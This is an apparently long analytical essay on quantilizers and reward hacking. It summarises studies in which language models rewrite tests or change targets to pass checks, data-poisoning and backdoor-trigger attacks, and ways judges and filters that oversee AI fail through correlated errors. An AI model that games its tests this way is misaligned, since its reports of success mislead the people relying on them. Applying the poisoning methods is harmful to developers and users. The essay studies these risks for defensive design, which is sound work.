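The pinball results don't show amplification either. As q fell, the quantilizers' game scores showed no clear trend, whereas the proxy score rose steadily in the other two games. The game score should have climbed if the best recordings had contained the ball trap and the network had learned it, so either few players used the trick or the network failed to learn it. An agent that can't reproduce its best demonstrations can't reproduce the exploits among them, so poor copying may hide amplification that a more capable imitator would show.

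### Poisoned answers under best-of-N

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, planted a known share of bad demonstrations and then selected strongly. Their hypothetical attacker wants a chatbot to mention a particular name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, favourably or unfavourably. They added answers that do this to two public datasets of human preferences, where they made up 2.3% of the demonstrations in one and 5.1% in the other. They trained a language model to imitate the demonstrations and a reward model on the preference comparisons, of which they had planted 4.6% and 1%. The language model then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers retrained it on the ones the reward model scored highest. They did this three times in total.

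The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of name, tone and dataset. Success meant that the wanted mentions kept increasing and ended up in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. In ten of the twelve favourable cases, they ended up in at least 95%. Unfavourable mentions were harder to instil, and in five of those cases they ended up in 3% or less.

One round of best-of-32 resembles a quantilizer with a q of about 3%, and it can make any answer at most 32 times as likely. With retraining between rounds, three rounds can multiply an answer's probability by up to 32³, or 32,768. If 2% of the demonstrations are bad, that bound still allows every answer to be bad. The attack always worked when the imitating model already made the targeted mention in more than 5.3% of its answers. At a rate of 5.3%, about 82% of batches of 32 contain at least one such answer for the reward model to select.

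The results depended heavily on the reward model. On average, the poisoned reward models ranked a planted answer above the genuine preferred one nearly 90% of the time. Clean reward models did so 22% of the time on one dataset and 65% on the other. When the researchers re-ranked the contaminated model's answers with a clean reward model, it picked few planted answers until most of the answers were planted.

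The derivation of the rule h/q assumes a fixed score, but a saboteur who contributes to the data behind both the demonstrations and the score can raise ε and h together. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest taking the two kinds of data from different sources.

A more recent study, *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), found no sign of amplification. In it, an AI agent works through a task command by command, and a second model chooses among several candidate actions at each turn. A judge labelled only 17 of 2,300 passing attempts (0.7%) as reward hacking, with at most three in any setting, and the number didn't grow under best-of-N. This is encouraging, because separate selection at every step has the weakest worst-case limit. But the experiment included no planted hacks, and with so few cases the comparison could easily miss a doubling.

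*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines selection among whole datasets. Developers often adopt a training dataset because it raises a benchmark score, which is a proxy. The researchers poisoned 2–10% of the examples in such datasets so that a trained model would misbehave whenever its input had a certain feature. In all 30 combinations of task, model and attack, the benchmark score rose, and the model misbehaved on 82–100% of inputs with that feature.

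A developer who chose datasets by benchmark score could therefore have adopted the poisoned ones. But on two of the three tasks, Wu and colleagues compared the scores with those of models that had received no extra training, so the improvement may have come from the harmless examples. The results don't show that a poisoned dataset would outscore a clean one.

### From 1.2% to 96%

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tracks a small, accidental contamination through two stages of training. The task is based on the game Countdown, in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can solve the problem honestly, rewrite the test so that any answer passes, or change the target to a number it knows how to reach. The proxy score is whether the test passes.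 Because the researchers can check the arithmetic against the original problem, they know exactly which passing answers are hacks.

They collected about 16,000 demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or some 190, were hacks, which o4-mini occasionally used when it couldn't find a solution. This filter is a very weak quantilizer. It keeps roughly 97% of the demonstrations, and every hack passes by definition, so it increases the share of hacks by only a few per cent of its original value.

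The researchers fine-tuned language models on these demonstrations and then used reinforcement learning on new problems, with the same tamperable test as the main reward. They had first tried reinforcement learning without the demonstrations on eight models, and only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had learned to hack. After fine-tuning, models that had not hacked before began to do so within 100 training steps. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96.3% of the time when it always gave its most probable output and 85.0% with ordinary random sampling.

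The same demonstrations had very different effects on other models. Qwen3-8B learned to hack more slowly but also reached a high rate. Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero. The rule h/q does not account for which model is learning, because a quantilizer samples from the base distribution it is given.

The demonstrations also seem to have influenced how Qwen2.5-7B cheated. It almost always rewrote the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack by reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target and left the test as it was.

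### Why reinforcement learning can exceed 1/q

A rise from 1.2% to 85% is about 70-fold. A quantilizer could produce it only if q were 1.4% or less and hacks outscored honest solutions. In Countdown-Code, the two score the same because both pass the test. If a model solves a problem honestly half the time and hacks 1.2% of the time, a random choice among its passing answers will be a hack only 2.3% of the time. Selection alone would produce mostly hacks only on problems the model almost never solves honestly. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, honest success fell as hacking spread, so training was replacing correct solutions with hacks.

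Reinforcement learning can do this because its base distribution keeps changing. A quantilizer selects once from a fixed source, whereas a reinforcement learner repeatedly updates the model and selects from the updated model's samples, so small advantages compound. If hacks did outscore everything else, and a developer repeatedly retrained a model on the top half of its own answers, a 1.2% share of hacks would double each round and reach 77% after six rounds, even though no round had a q below 50%. A quantilizer's designer sets the total amount of selection in advance. In reinforcement learning, that amount depends on the length of training and the strength of each update, and a KL penalty limits only the average change.

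When hacks and honest answers score the same, the outcome depends on how learning on one problem affects the others. *Wrong the Same Way* measured this in a network small enough for the researchers to calculate the probability of every answer. The network learned 64 multiplication problems from data in which 3% of the answers were planted wrong ones that the marking program accepts. Choosing at random among a problem's accepted answers gives a planted one 12.8% of the time, averaged over the problems. A quantilizer whose q equalled each problem's pass rate would do the same. The rate varies widely between problems. For the easiest problem, 87% of the training answers are correct, and planted answers make up about 3% of the accepted ones. For the hardest, only about 1% are correct, and planted answers make up about 80% of the accepted ones.

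Reinforcement learning lowered the share of planted answers from 12.8% to 2.5% when each planted answer worked on only one problem. When the same answer worked on all 64, the share rose to an average of 16%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times as high, it rose by an average of 60 percentage points. Because the problems share parameters, training on a problem where the planted answer works tends to make that answer more likely on the others, and training on one where it fails tends to make it less likely. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems on which the answer worked no longer mattered.

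This may explain some of what happened in Countdown-Code. An honest solution works for only one problem, but a rewritten test passes whatever the numbers are, so training reinforces the hack on every problem where the model tries it.

The starting rate of hacking is therefore a poor guide to the final one. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded when hacks made up at least half of the sampled answers in 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems. Some models that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach that point, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. Sampling more answers per problem made models reach it sooner. If 0.1% of answers are hacks, a batch of 16 contains one about 1.6% of the time and a batch of 64 about 6% of the time, so larger batches give training more chances to find and reward the exploit. The order of the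 problems also mattered, and one order allowed nearly twice as much training before hacking took over.

### Removing the hacks before training

Khalifa and colleagues also removed every hack from the demonstrations before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, the model most susceptible to them, and left the reinforcement learning unchanged. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the problems legitimately, more than with any other remedy they tried.

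Preventing hacks by filtering the demonstrations was easier here than it would usually be. The researchers could check the arithmetic, so their filter caught every hack and had no false positives. Qwen2.5-7B was also one of the six models that didn't hack under reinforcement learning alone. Cleaning the demonstrations can't be expected to stop a model like Qwen2.5-3B, which found its exploit without seeing any demonstrations.

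The other remedies worked during reinforcement learning. All of them held the hacking rate below 20%, but some greatly reduced honest performance. When the researchers told the model not to modify the test, honest success settled at around 40% with a mild instruction and fell to zero with a stern one. They also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model about the loophole during training and leaving that out afterwards. The model hacked almost constantly in training and hardly at all in later use, but its honest performance suffered early on and only partly recovered.

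Penalties worked better. When the researchers subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 for each hack they detected, honest success recovered and kept improving. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more. With a quantilizer, the size of the penalty would make no difference, because a quantilizer uses only the ranking, and all three penalties rank hacks between honest solutions and failures.

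The penalties also helped on tasks outside the training set. After the full training without penalties, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 38% of its passing solutions to HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 3% before any of the training. With penalties, it cheated in as few as 15%.

Most developers don't have an exact way to recognise hacks. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) tested an imperfect detector on a model's answers that had the correct final result. The researchers discarded the answers it flagged and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Of the answers they kept, 88% passed further tests meant to separate real reasoning from shortcuts, compared with 71% of those kept using a rival detector. If the failures were hacks, the cleaned set was still 12% contaminated, ten times the share that was enough to corrupt Qwen2.5-7B. The fine-tuned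 models still did better on the real task than models given any other remedy in the study.

### Does the number of bad examples matter, or their share?

To see how the amount of contamination affects the result, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 demonstrations in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. They trained three models with about 3 billion parameters on each set before reinforcement learning. Hacking began latest with the 5% set. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% with all three sets. The other two models levelled off at about 45–52% with the 10% and 20% sets. With the 5% set, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%.

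They conclude that the share of hacks matters, rather than the number. But the number also rose, from 100 to 200 to 400, so these results can't separate the two. A more informative comparison is with their main experiment, where Llama-3.2-3B learned from about 190 hacks among 15,599 demonstrations and hacked less than 20% of the time. With fewer hacks but a larger share, 100 among 2,000 demonstrations, it hacked about 80% of the time. The smaller set also gave the model much less practice at solving problems honestly, which may account for part of the difference.

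Honest demonstrations may counteract a model's tendency to cheat. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 60% of the time if it had seen no demonstrations, but about 19% of the time if it had first learned from the set that was 95% honest.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text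 as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

Khalifa and colleagues' models needed a higher concentration of bad examples than the models in the poisoning study, more likely because of the trigger than because of their size. In the poisoning study, every training example that contained the trigger also showed the bad behaviour, so adding clean text didn't change what followed the trigger. In Countdown-Code, honest and hacked answers respond to the same kind of problem, so each additional honest answer trains the model towards honesty on problems where it might hack. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that their models needed more bad examples because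 they were much smaller, but this fits poorly with the poisoning study, whose smallest models had about a fifth as many parameters as theirs.

If this is right, both results can hold, and the overall value of ε can badly mislead a quantilizer's designer. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An auditor drawing random passages would need nearly two million for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. But in situations that contain the trigger, ε is close to 100% before any selection. Neither a larger q nor plain imitation gives any protection there. The same study found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one of its backdoors.

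### How common cheating is in real demonstrations

Measured rates of cheating vary widely with the demonstrator and the task. Among AI systems, 1.2% of o4-mini's passing Countdown answers were cheats, as were 0.7% of passing attempts in the study of turn-by-turn selection. In Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8 Max, by contrast, 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer. A developer who used that model's successes as demonstrations would start with mostly bad ones.

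The Chicago school study estimated that serious cheating by teachers occurred in at least 4–5% of classrooms a year. Those teachers had strong incentives to raise their pupils' scores. People who record demonstrations for a fixed fee may have less reason to cheat, but contractors whose pay depends on passing an automatic check have incentives more like the teachers'.

Deliberate sabotage is harder to quantify. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text as it appears in training data, which would contaminate about 0.27% of one widely used dataset. Nobody has shown that an attack on that scale has happened.

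The AI figures are shares of answers that had already passed a test. Among all attempts, the share of hacks is lower, especially on hard tasks where most honest attempts fail. If a designer ranked the passing answers by a finer score, such as speed or brevity, a 1.2% share of hacks could rise to as much as 24% at q = 5%. Hacks that rewrite the test need very little code, so a score that rewards brevity could well rank them at the top.

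## Is it better to remove harmful actions before selection or after it?

Khalifa and colleagues cleaned their demonstrations before training on them. A designer could instead let the quantilizer select first and then check only the actions it kept, which is far less work. Both orders leave the same actions if the score cut-off stays the same. The results differ only when the order also changes something else, such as where the cut-off falls or what evidence the checker has.

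The checker, or filter, may be a person, a program or a language model. Its recall r is the share of harmful actions it removes, and its false-alarm rate f is the share of harmless actions it removes.

### Why the order makes no difference by itself

A quantilizer selects from the top fraction q of the actions on its list, so filtering the list first can change the cut-off score. If the filter removes high-scoring actions, lower-scoring ones take their places in the top q. The order would not matter if neither test affected the other, because the same actions would pass both.

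In this example, 1,000 of 100,000 equally likely actions are harmful (ε = 1%), and the harmful ones all rank first. With q = 5% and no filter, the quantilizer keeps 5,000 actions, and 20% of them are harmful. The next case adds a filter with r = 90% and f = 5%.

- Filtering first removes 900 harmful and 4,950 harmless actions, leaving 94,150. The top 5% of these is about 4,708 actions, of which 100 are harmful, or 2.1%.
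- Filtering afterwards removes 900 harmful and 200 harmless actions from the 5,000 selected. That leaves 3,900, of which 100 are harmful, or 2.6%.

The same 100 harmful actions survive either way, but filtering afterwards leaves fewer harmless ones alongside them. A slightly wider cut-off of 5.85% removes the difference. With stricter selection, the gap is much larger:

| Cut-off q | Harmful share, no filter | Filter first | Filter afterwards | Cut-off at which filtering afterwards matches |
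|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.53% | 0.55% | 20.7% |
| 5% | 20% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 5.85% |
| 2% | 50% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 100% | 11% | 100% | 1.9% |

At q = 1% every selected action is harmful, so filtering after selection leaves only the 100 harmful actions that the filter misses. The designer can avoid this by checking actions in order, from the highest score down, until enough have passed. This gives the same result as filtering first, without checking the tens of thousands of actions that score too low to be selected.

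### What favours each order

Filtering after selection takes 5,000 checks instead of 100,000. At five minutes each, that is about ten working weeks for one person instead of four years. Flags are also more likely to be correct (about 82% are, compared with 15% when the filter runs first), because selection has already made harmful actions 20 times as common. If somebody reviews each flag before removing the action, they will see 200 false alarms instead of 4,950.

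Filtering after selection saves fewer checks if the designer reuses the data for other tasks. After 20 selections that don't overlap, the filter has checked the whole list anyway.

Filtering first protects whatever the designer later trains on the data. It can also use better evidence, because a recorded demonstration may come with logs of what happened, while a newly proposed plan has no results yet. *BenchShield* (2026) shows how inaccurate a filter can be without such logs. A language model received the task, a transcript of an AI agent's work and the reported outcome, but no records from the host computer. It missed 65% of the reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs.

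In the example, a filter that poor would raise the harmful share from 20% to 34% if it ran before selection and to 30% if it ran after it. A filter whose mistakes are unrelated to the score lowers the harmful share only if r is greater than f.

Other tests are more encouraging. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for spotting reward hacking, two general-purpose models were right more than 93% of the time. But the four strongest models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two collections with long records of tool use than on the other open-ended material. A filter that was 93% accurate on both harmful and harmless actions would cut the harmful share in the example from 20% to 1.5% if it ran before selection. At 80% accuracy, it would cut the share to 5%.

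The order matters for filters that learn what is normal from the data they check, even if the score cut-off is fixed. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of attacks on training data, explains that many defences look for outliers, on the theory that a poisoned example must differ from the rest to have any effect. In our example, harmful actions make up 1% of the full list but 20% of the selection, so a filter fitted to the selection could accept them as normal. The designer should fit the filter to the full list, or better still to trusted examples, and then apply it to the selection.

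Even a filter fitted to the full list may fail against a deliberate attacker. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) points out that an attacker can choose poisoned examples that shift the filter's boundaries. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, built attacks that evaded a range of common outlier filters, partly by placing poisoned examples close together so that each had normal-looking neighbours. With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24%.

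A designer who plans to train an imitator could also leave the bad demonstrations in and limit their influence. In *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) split the data at random into batches small enough that at most about a third of them can contain a corrupted example. At each step, their method learns from the batch with the median loss, which measures how badly the model fits the data. On a simulated hopping robot, performance barely changed with up to 20% of the data corrupted. This protects imitation, but it may not suit a quantilizer, because the method might also reduce the influence of the rare, unusually good demonstrations that a quantilizer depends on.

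### What to do when the filter flags a choice

A quantilizer takes one action at a time, so the filter doesn't have to check the whole selection in advance. The agent can draw an action and draw again if the filter flags it. In the example, this takes about 1.3 checks per decision, and the agent still ends up with a harmful action 2.6% of the time.

Allowing more redraws can't lower that figure. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe the same limit for language models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. If the tests sometimes pass faulty programs, extra attempts make it more likely that some program passes, without making a passing program more likely to be correct. When the researchers penalized each faulty program that got through, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty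 for the attempts themselves. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be faulty.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) analyses how fast this risk grows. Suppose a check passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If one answer in N passes, the paper's definitions imply that the chance a passing answer is wrong is (N − 1) × 0.01/0.99. That is 9% when N is 10 and 49% when N is 50.

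For a quantilizer, a run of flags therefore suggests that harmful actions are unusually common among those selected in that situation. In the example, the filter flags five draws in a row in only about one in 2,000 decisions. If 90% of the selected actions in some situation were harmful, the filter would flag five in a row 36% of the time, and nearly half of the actions it passed would be harmful. After several flags in a row, the agent should stop and ask a person.

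A more cautious agent would do nothing after a single flag. If doing nothing is harmless, the chance of harm falls to 2% (20% × 10%). The filter doesn't make any other action more likely, so the original bound of 1/q still holds. However, the agent would do nothing in 22% of its decisions.

### When the filter misses the highest-scoring harm

The calculations so far assume that the filter catches high-scoring and low-scoring harmful actions equally well. Suppose that only 300 of the 1,000 harmful actions are in the top 5%, where they make up 6% of the actions before filtering. If the filter's 100 misses were spread evenly across the 1,000, about 30 would be among those 300, and filtering first would reduce the harmful share to 0.6%. If all 100 misses were among the 300, filtering first would reduce it only to 2.1%.

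A filter that catches 90% of all harmful actions then cuts the harmful share by only about two-thirds, because it catches just 67% of the harmful actions that score high enough to be selected. Changing the order of filtering and selection doesn't help, because in either order selection keeps the high-scoring harmful actions that the filter misses.

This can happen whenever the same quality helps a harmful action score well and pass the filter. A confident, well-written plan may get a high score from a reward model and also reassure a reviewer. The risk is greater if the scorer and the reviewer are both language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges tend to accept a wrong answer if they would have given the same one. Better models won't necessarily fix this, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found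 that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. Using models from different providers may not help either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider.

A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models on a panel were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The researchers estimated that the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges.

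Majority voting can make a filter worse. Suppose 15% of harmful actions each have a two-thirds chance of fooling any given judge, and the rest never do. A single judge then passes 10% of harmful actions, a majority of three passes 11%, and a majority of a very large panel passes nearly 15%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that, with enough candidates to choose from, voting lowers the accuracy of what gets through exactly when it increases the pass rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Real judges met this condition on a set of mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, but not on a set of science questions.

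The designer could instead remove anything that any judge flags. In the same example, three judges would then pass only 4.4% of harmful actions. But if each judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless actions and these errors were independent, the panel would wrongly remove 14%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same mistakes. But as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains, combining judges can't by itself expose an error that they all endorse.

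The designer should therefore measure recall on harmful actions that score well, separately for each kind of task. Iyengar found that pooling software tasks made a score look better at separating right answers from wrong ones than it was within a single task, partly because all the answers on easy tasks got higher scores.

### How filtering changes the worst case

Discarding data also weakens the cost bound. Let Z be the share of the base distribution that the filter keeps. Filtering first makes each remaining action 1/Z times as likely, and selection can then multiply that by up to 1/q, so the worst-case factor is 1/(qZ). With q = 5%, a filter that keeps 94% of the data raises the factor from 20 to about 21. A filter that discards half the data but fails to remove the harmful actions raises it from 20 to 40.

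When the filter runs after selection, Z is the share of the selection that the filter keeps. In the example, Z is 78% and the factor is 26. In either order, the factor is one divided by the share of the original distribution that remains after both steps.

This makes it risky to remove everything that looks slightly odd just to be safe. If the filter halves the data, the designer has to double q to restore the original bound. A designer who can prove that the filter removes at least a share r of the harm can multiply the factor by 1 − r. With r = 90%, the example's factor drops from 21 to 2.1. But the proof has to cover every kind of harm, weighted by severity, and high recall on familiar examples isn't enough to establish that.

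### A second check with different flaws

Drug discovery provides a large real-world test of filtering after selection. Chemists use docking programs to estimate how well each molecule in a huge library would bind to a protein. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, found that a few molecules rank high only because of flaws in the scoring. In one screen of 1.3 billion molecules, more than 98% of the top 100 had an incorrect chemical form. Such molecules were almost absent beyond the top 100,000. They were hard to prevent because they were rare and the scoring flaws differed from one protein to another.

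In *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024), researchers rescored the top molecules with a different method, hoping it would have different flaws. They then made and tested 128 high-ranking molecules. None of the 39 flagged by the second method worked, while 51 of the other 89 did. The 38 unflagged molecules that failed may have been ordinary failures rather than cheats, so the experiment shows that the flags were reliable but not what share of the cheats the filter caught.

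The results depended on which second method the researchers used. According to Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), they also tried two methods that needed more computing power. One flagged 37 of the 39 cheats and no working molecules, but the other flagged at most 24 cheats and also flagged 9 working molecules. When they looked back at screens for other proteins, they found that the original second method had flagged one potent molecule in each of three screens.

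These results support selecting first and then independently checking the few actions that remain, which takes less work. Running the more demanding methods on more than a billion molecules would have been impractical. But molecules don't adapt to the test, whereas a saboteur who knew about both checks could try to pass both.

### Should a quantilizer discard the very top?

If cheats are concentrated at the top of the ranking, a designer could avoid them without a filter by choosing from lower down. Lyu and colleagues suggest taking 20 molecules from each of five bands of the top million, ranging from the first 100 to the last 900,000. In simulations of large libraries, this cut the share of cheats from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

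An ordinary quantilizer would do better than the bands on the simplest example, in which the 10,000 top-scoring molecules out of a billion are all cheats. Choosing at random from the top million would give a cheat only 1% of the time, whereas the bands take 60 of their 100 picks from the top 10,000. Lyu and colleagues note that scores may differ little within the top million, so choosing evenly from it might lose little quality.

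A designer could also drop the top slice altogether. In the running example, dropping the top 1% from a 5% selection removes every harmful action. But the quantilizer then draws from only 4% of the base distribution, so the worst-case factor rises from 20 to 25. A saboteur who knew about the rule could try to make the harmful actions rank just below the top 1%, where their share of the selection would rise from 20% to 25%.

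When scores overlap, the benefit is smaller. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, dropping the top 1% reduces the harmful share from 12% to about 7%. A plain quantilizer would need a q of about 10% to get the same share, and its harmless actions would score 1.79 on average instead of 1.98. So dropping the top gives better actions for the same expected harm if the designer is right about the distributions. If the designer is wrong, the worst-case factor is 25, compared with 10 for the 10% quantilizer.

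AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent of a quantilizer's distribution?* concludes that the idea is probably good but has no provable guarantee. The cost bound does still apply, with a factor of 25, but nothing guarantees an improvement over the plain quantilizer. If the designer knows only a limit on the score's average error, *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* finds that the plain quantilizer is always best. To justify dropping the top, the designer needs some further reason to think the errors are concentrated there.

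*Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, an online discussion, considers going further and always taking the action at the 99th percentile. With 100,000 equally likely actions, that would make one action 100,000 times as likely as before, which would be disastrous if that action were harmful. One reply says that cutting off the top may be fine for stacking blocks, where a very good plan is enough, but that for curing cancer, the plans that could succeed may all be in the part the designer removes.

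The worst errors may also occur below the highest scores. *AISC team report: soft optimization, Bayes and Goodhart*, from a 2023 research programme, describes simulations in which the errors in scores came from several sources, each with a different typical size. Expected true value fell at some middling scores and rose again above them.

A designer can look for such dips by checking a random sample from each part of the ranking. For a 5% selection, this could mean checking 300 actions in each percentage point, or 1,500 in total. If all 300 in a percentage point are harmless, the designer can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the actions there are harmful. If the checks find harmful actions only in the top percentage point, the designer has a reason to drop it.

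## Can a model trained on cleaned demonstrations still behave harmfully?

If a designer deletes a harmful action from a fixed list, its probability falls to zero and a quantilizer can't select it. Deleting harmful demonstrations from a model's training data changes what the model learns, but the model may still produce harmful actions. It generalises to situations that the demonstrations don't cover, and a language model gives at least a little probability to every possible output. If the quantilizer selects from the model's outputs, the relevant contamination rate is the probability that the model produces a harmful action, which can be well above zero even when the training data contains none.

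### How selection multiplies imitation error

The total variation distance between two distributions, written η, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of actions. Suppose the clean distribution never produces a harmful action, and the trained model is within η of it. Then:

1. The harmful actions are one such set, so the model gives them a total probability of at most η.
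2. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the model does.
3. The quantilizer therefore picks a harmful action with probability at most η/q.

If the filter missed some harmful demonstrations, with a share of ε, the limit is (ε + η)/q.

For example, suppose a model imitates the clean demonstrators 99% of the time and, the other 1% of the time, takes harmful actions that none of them took, so its η is 1%. If the harmful actions rank first, a quantilizer with q = 1% takes only harmful actions. To keep the harmful share below 0.1% at that cut-off, the designer needs an η below 0.001%.

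This is a worst case, because much of the difference between a model and its demonstrators is probably harmless, such as a different choice of words. Selection increases the risk only from errors that are both harmful and high-scoring. But a designer who knows only the size of η can't tell which kind of errors the model makes.

The training loss won't reveal the problem either. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each demonstrated action. Moving 1% of the model's probability to harmful actions, and shrinking everything else in proportion, raises the loss on clean demonstrations by only 0.01 nats. Moving 0.001% raises it by 0.00001 nats. If the loss typically varies by about 1 nat from one action to the next, measuring the average to within 0.00001 nats would take around 10 billion demonstrations. Sampling the model's own actions and checking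 them for harm requires far fewer samples, about 300,000 if none are harmful. Checking the archive of demonstrations instead would miss any harmful actions that the model added.

Errors also build up when the quantilizer selects whole plans. An error of 0.001% per step can reach 0.1% over 100 steps, and selection with q = 1% can then raise it to 10%.

### A reward hacker trained on honest answers

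Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) showed in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that a model can learn to cheat from demonstrations that contain no cheating. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by special-casing, which means including an exception just for the wrong one. The experiment had three steps:

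1. They generated answers under a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case. The model did so 28% of the time.
2. They drew ten answers per problem to find honest ones, then removed any remaining hacks. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained the same model on these honest answers with the system prompt removed.

The trained model hacked significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers trained on honest answers but kept the prompt that had produced them, hacking fell. The increase therefore depended on pairing the honest answers with a more innocent prompt.

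The likely explanation is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. In one example, the model considered writing a condition to get around the incorrect tests, then wrote the correct program. Training on such examples without the prompt teaches the model to think about the tests without being asked, which may lead it to hack them on another problem.

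One reader of the post suspected that the result was unsurprising because the reasoning was so suspicious. Azarbal replied with ten random examples and judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious. The researchers agree that the reasoning matters, but say they were surprised that its effect could outweigh a set of answers that were all honest. They had not tried training on the programs alone, which would show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning.

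Another reader suggested that filtering had removed the problems where the model tends to hack, leaving those where it talks about hacking but doesn't do it. Drawing ten answers per problem reduces this bias, because even a problem that often leads to hacks usually yields at least one honest answer among the ten.

Another objection was that the language model judging the answers might have missed some hacks. Azarbal found two or three that it had missed and removed them. The dataset was small enough to check many of the answers by hand. The researchers had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed. Undetected hacks are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the evidence still comes from one small dataset and a variant of it.

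The effect also depended on how much a model hacked before training. When the researchers trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers without the prompt, GPT-4o hacked more, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high initial hacking rates, hacked less. One reader suggested that the examples teach a model both to consider hacking and to answer honestly, so a model that already considers hacking has only to learn honesty. Even so, every model hacked more after this training than after training with the prompt left in.

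Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. It would still be a serious problem for a quantilizer that ranked programs by how many tests they pass, because one test is wrong and the top-scoring programs would therefore all be hacks.

### Why cleaning worked in Countdown-Code

In Countdown-Code, by contrast, removing the hacks from the demonstrations kept Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate near zero, even during later reinforcement learning that would have rewarded hacking. Both teams removed essentially every hack, so filter quality doesn't explain the difference.

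The source of the honest answers may explain the difference. GPT-4o-mini was told to cheat if necessary and hacked 28% of the time, while only about 1.2% of o4-mini's passing answers in Countdown-Code were hacks. The honest answers from o4-mini probably contained fewer signs of intent to cheat. There were also about 15,400 of them, compared with 146 from GPT-4o-mini, so the model trained on them got much more practice at solving problems properly. Nobody has tested these factors separately.

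The two experiments suggest that a designer should consider how a demonstration was produced as well as what it shows. If a source cheats in a quarter of its answers, the other three-quarters may not be safe to train on.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Another difference is that o4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B come from different developers, while GPT-4o-mini learned from its own answers. This matters because of subliminal learning, an effect reported by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, in which one model picks up another's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more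 likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

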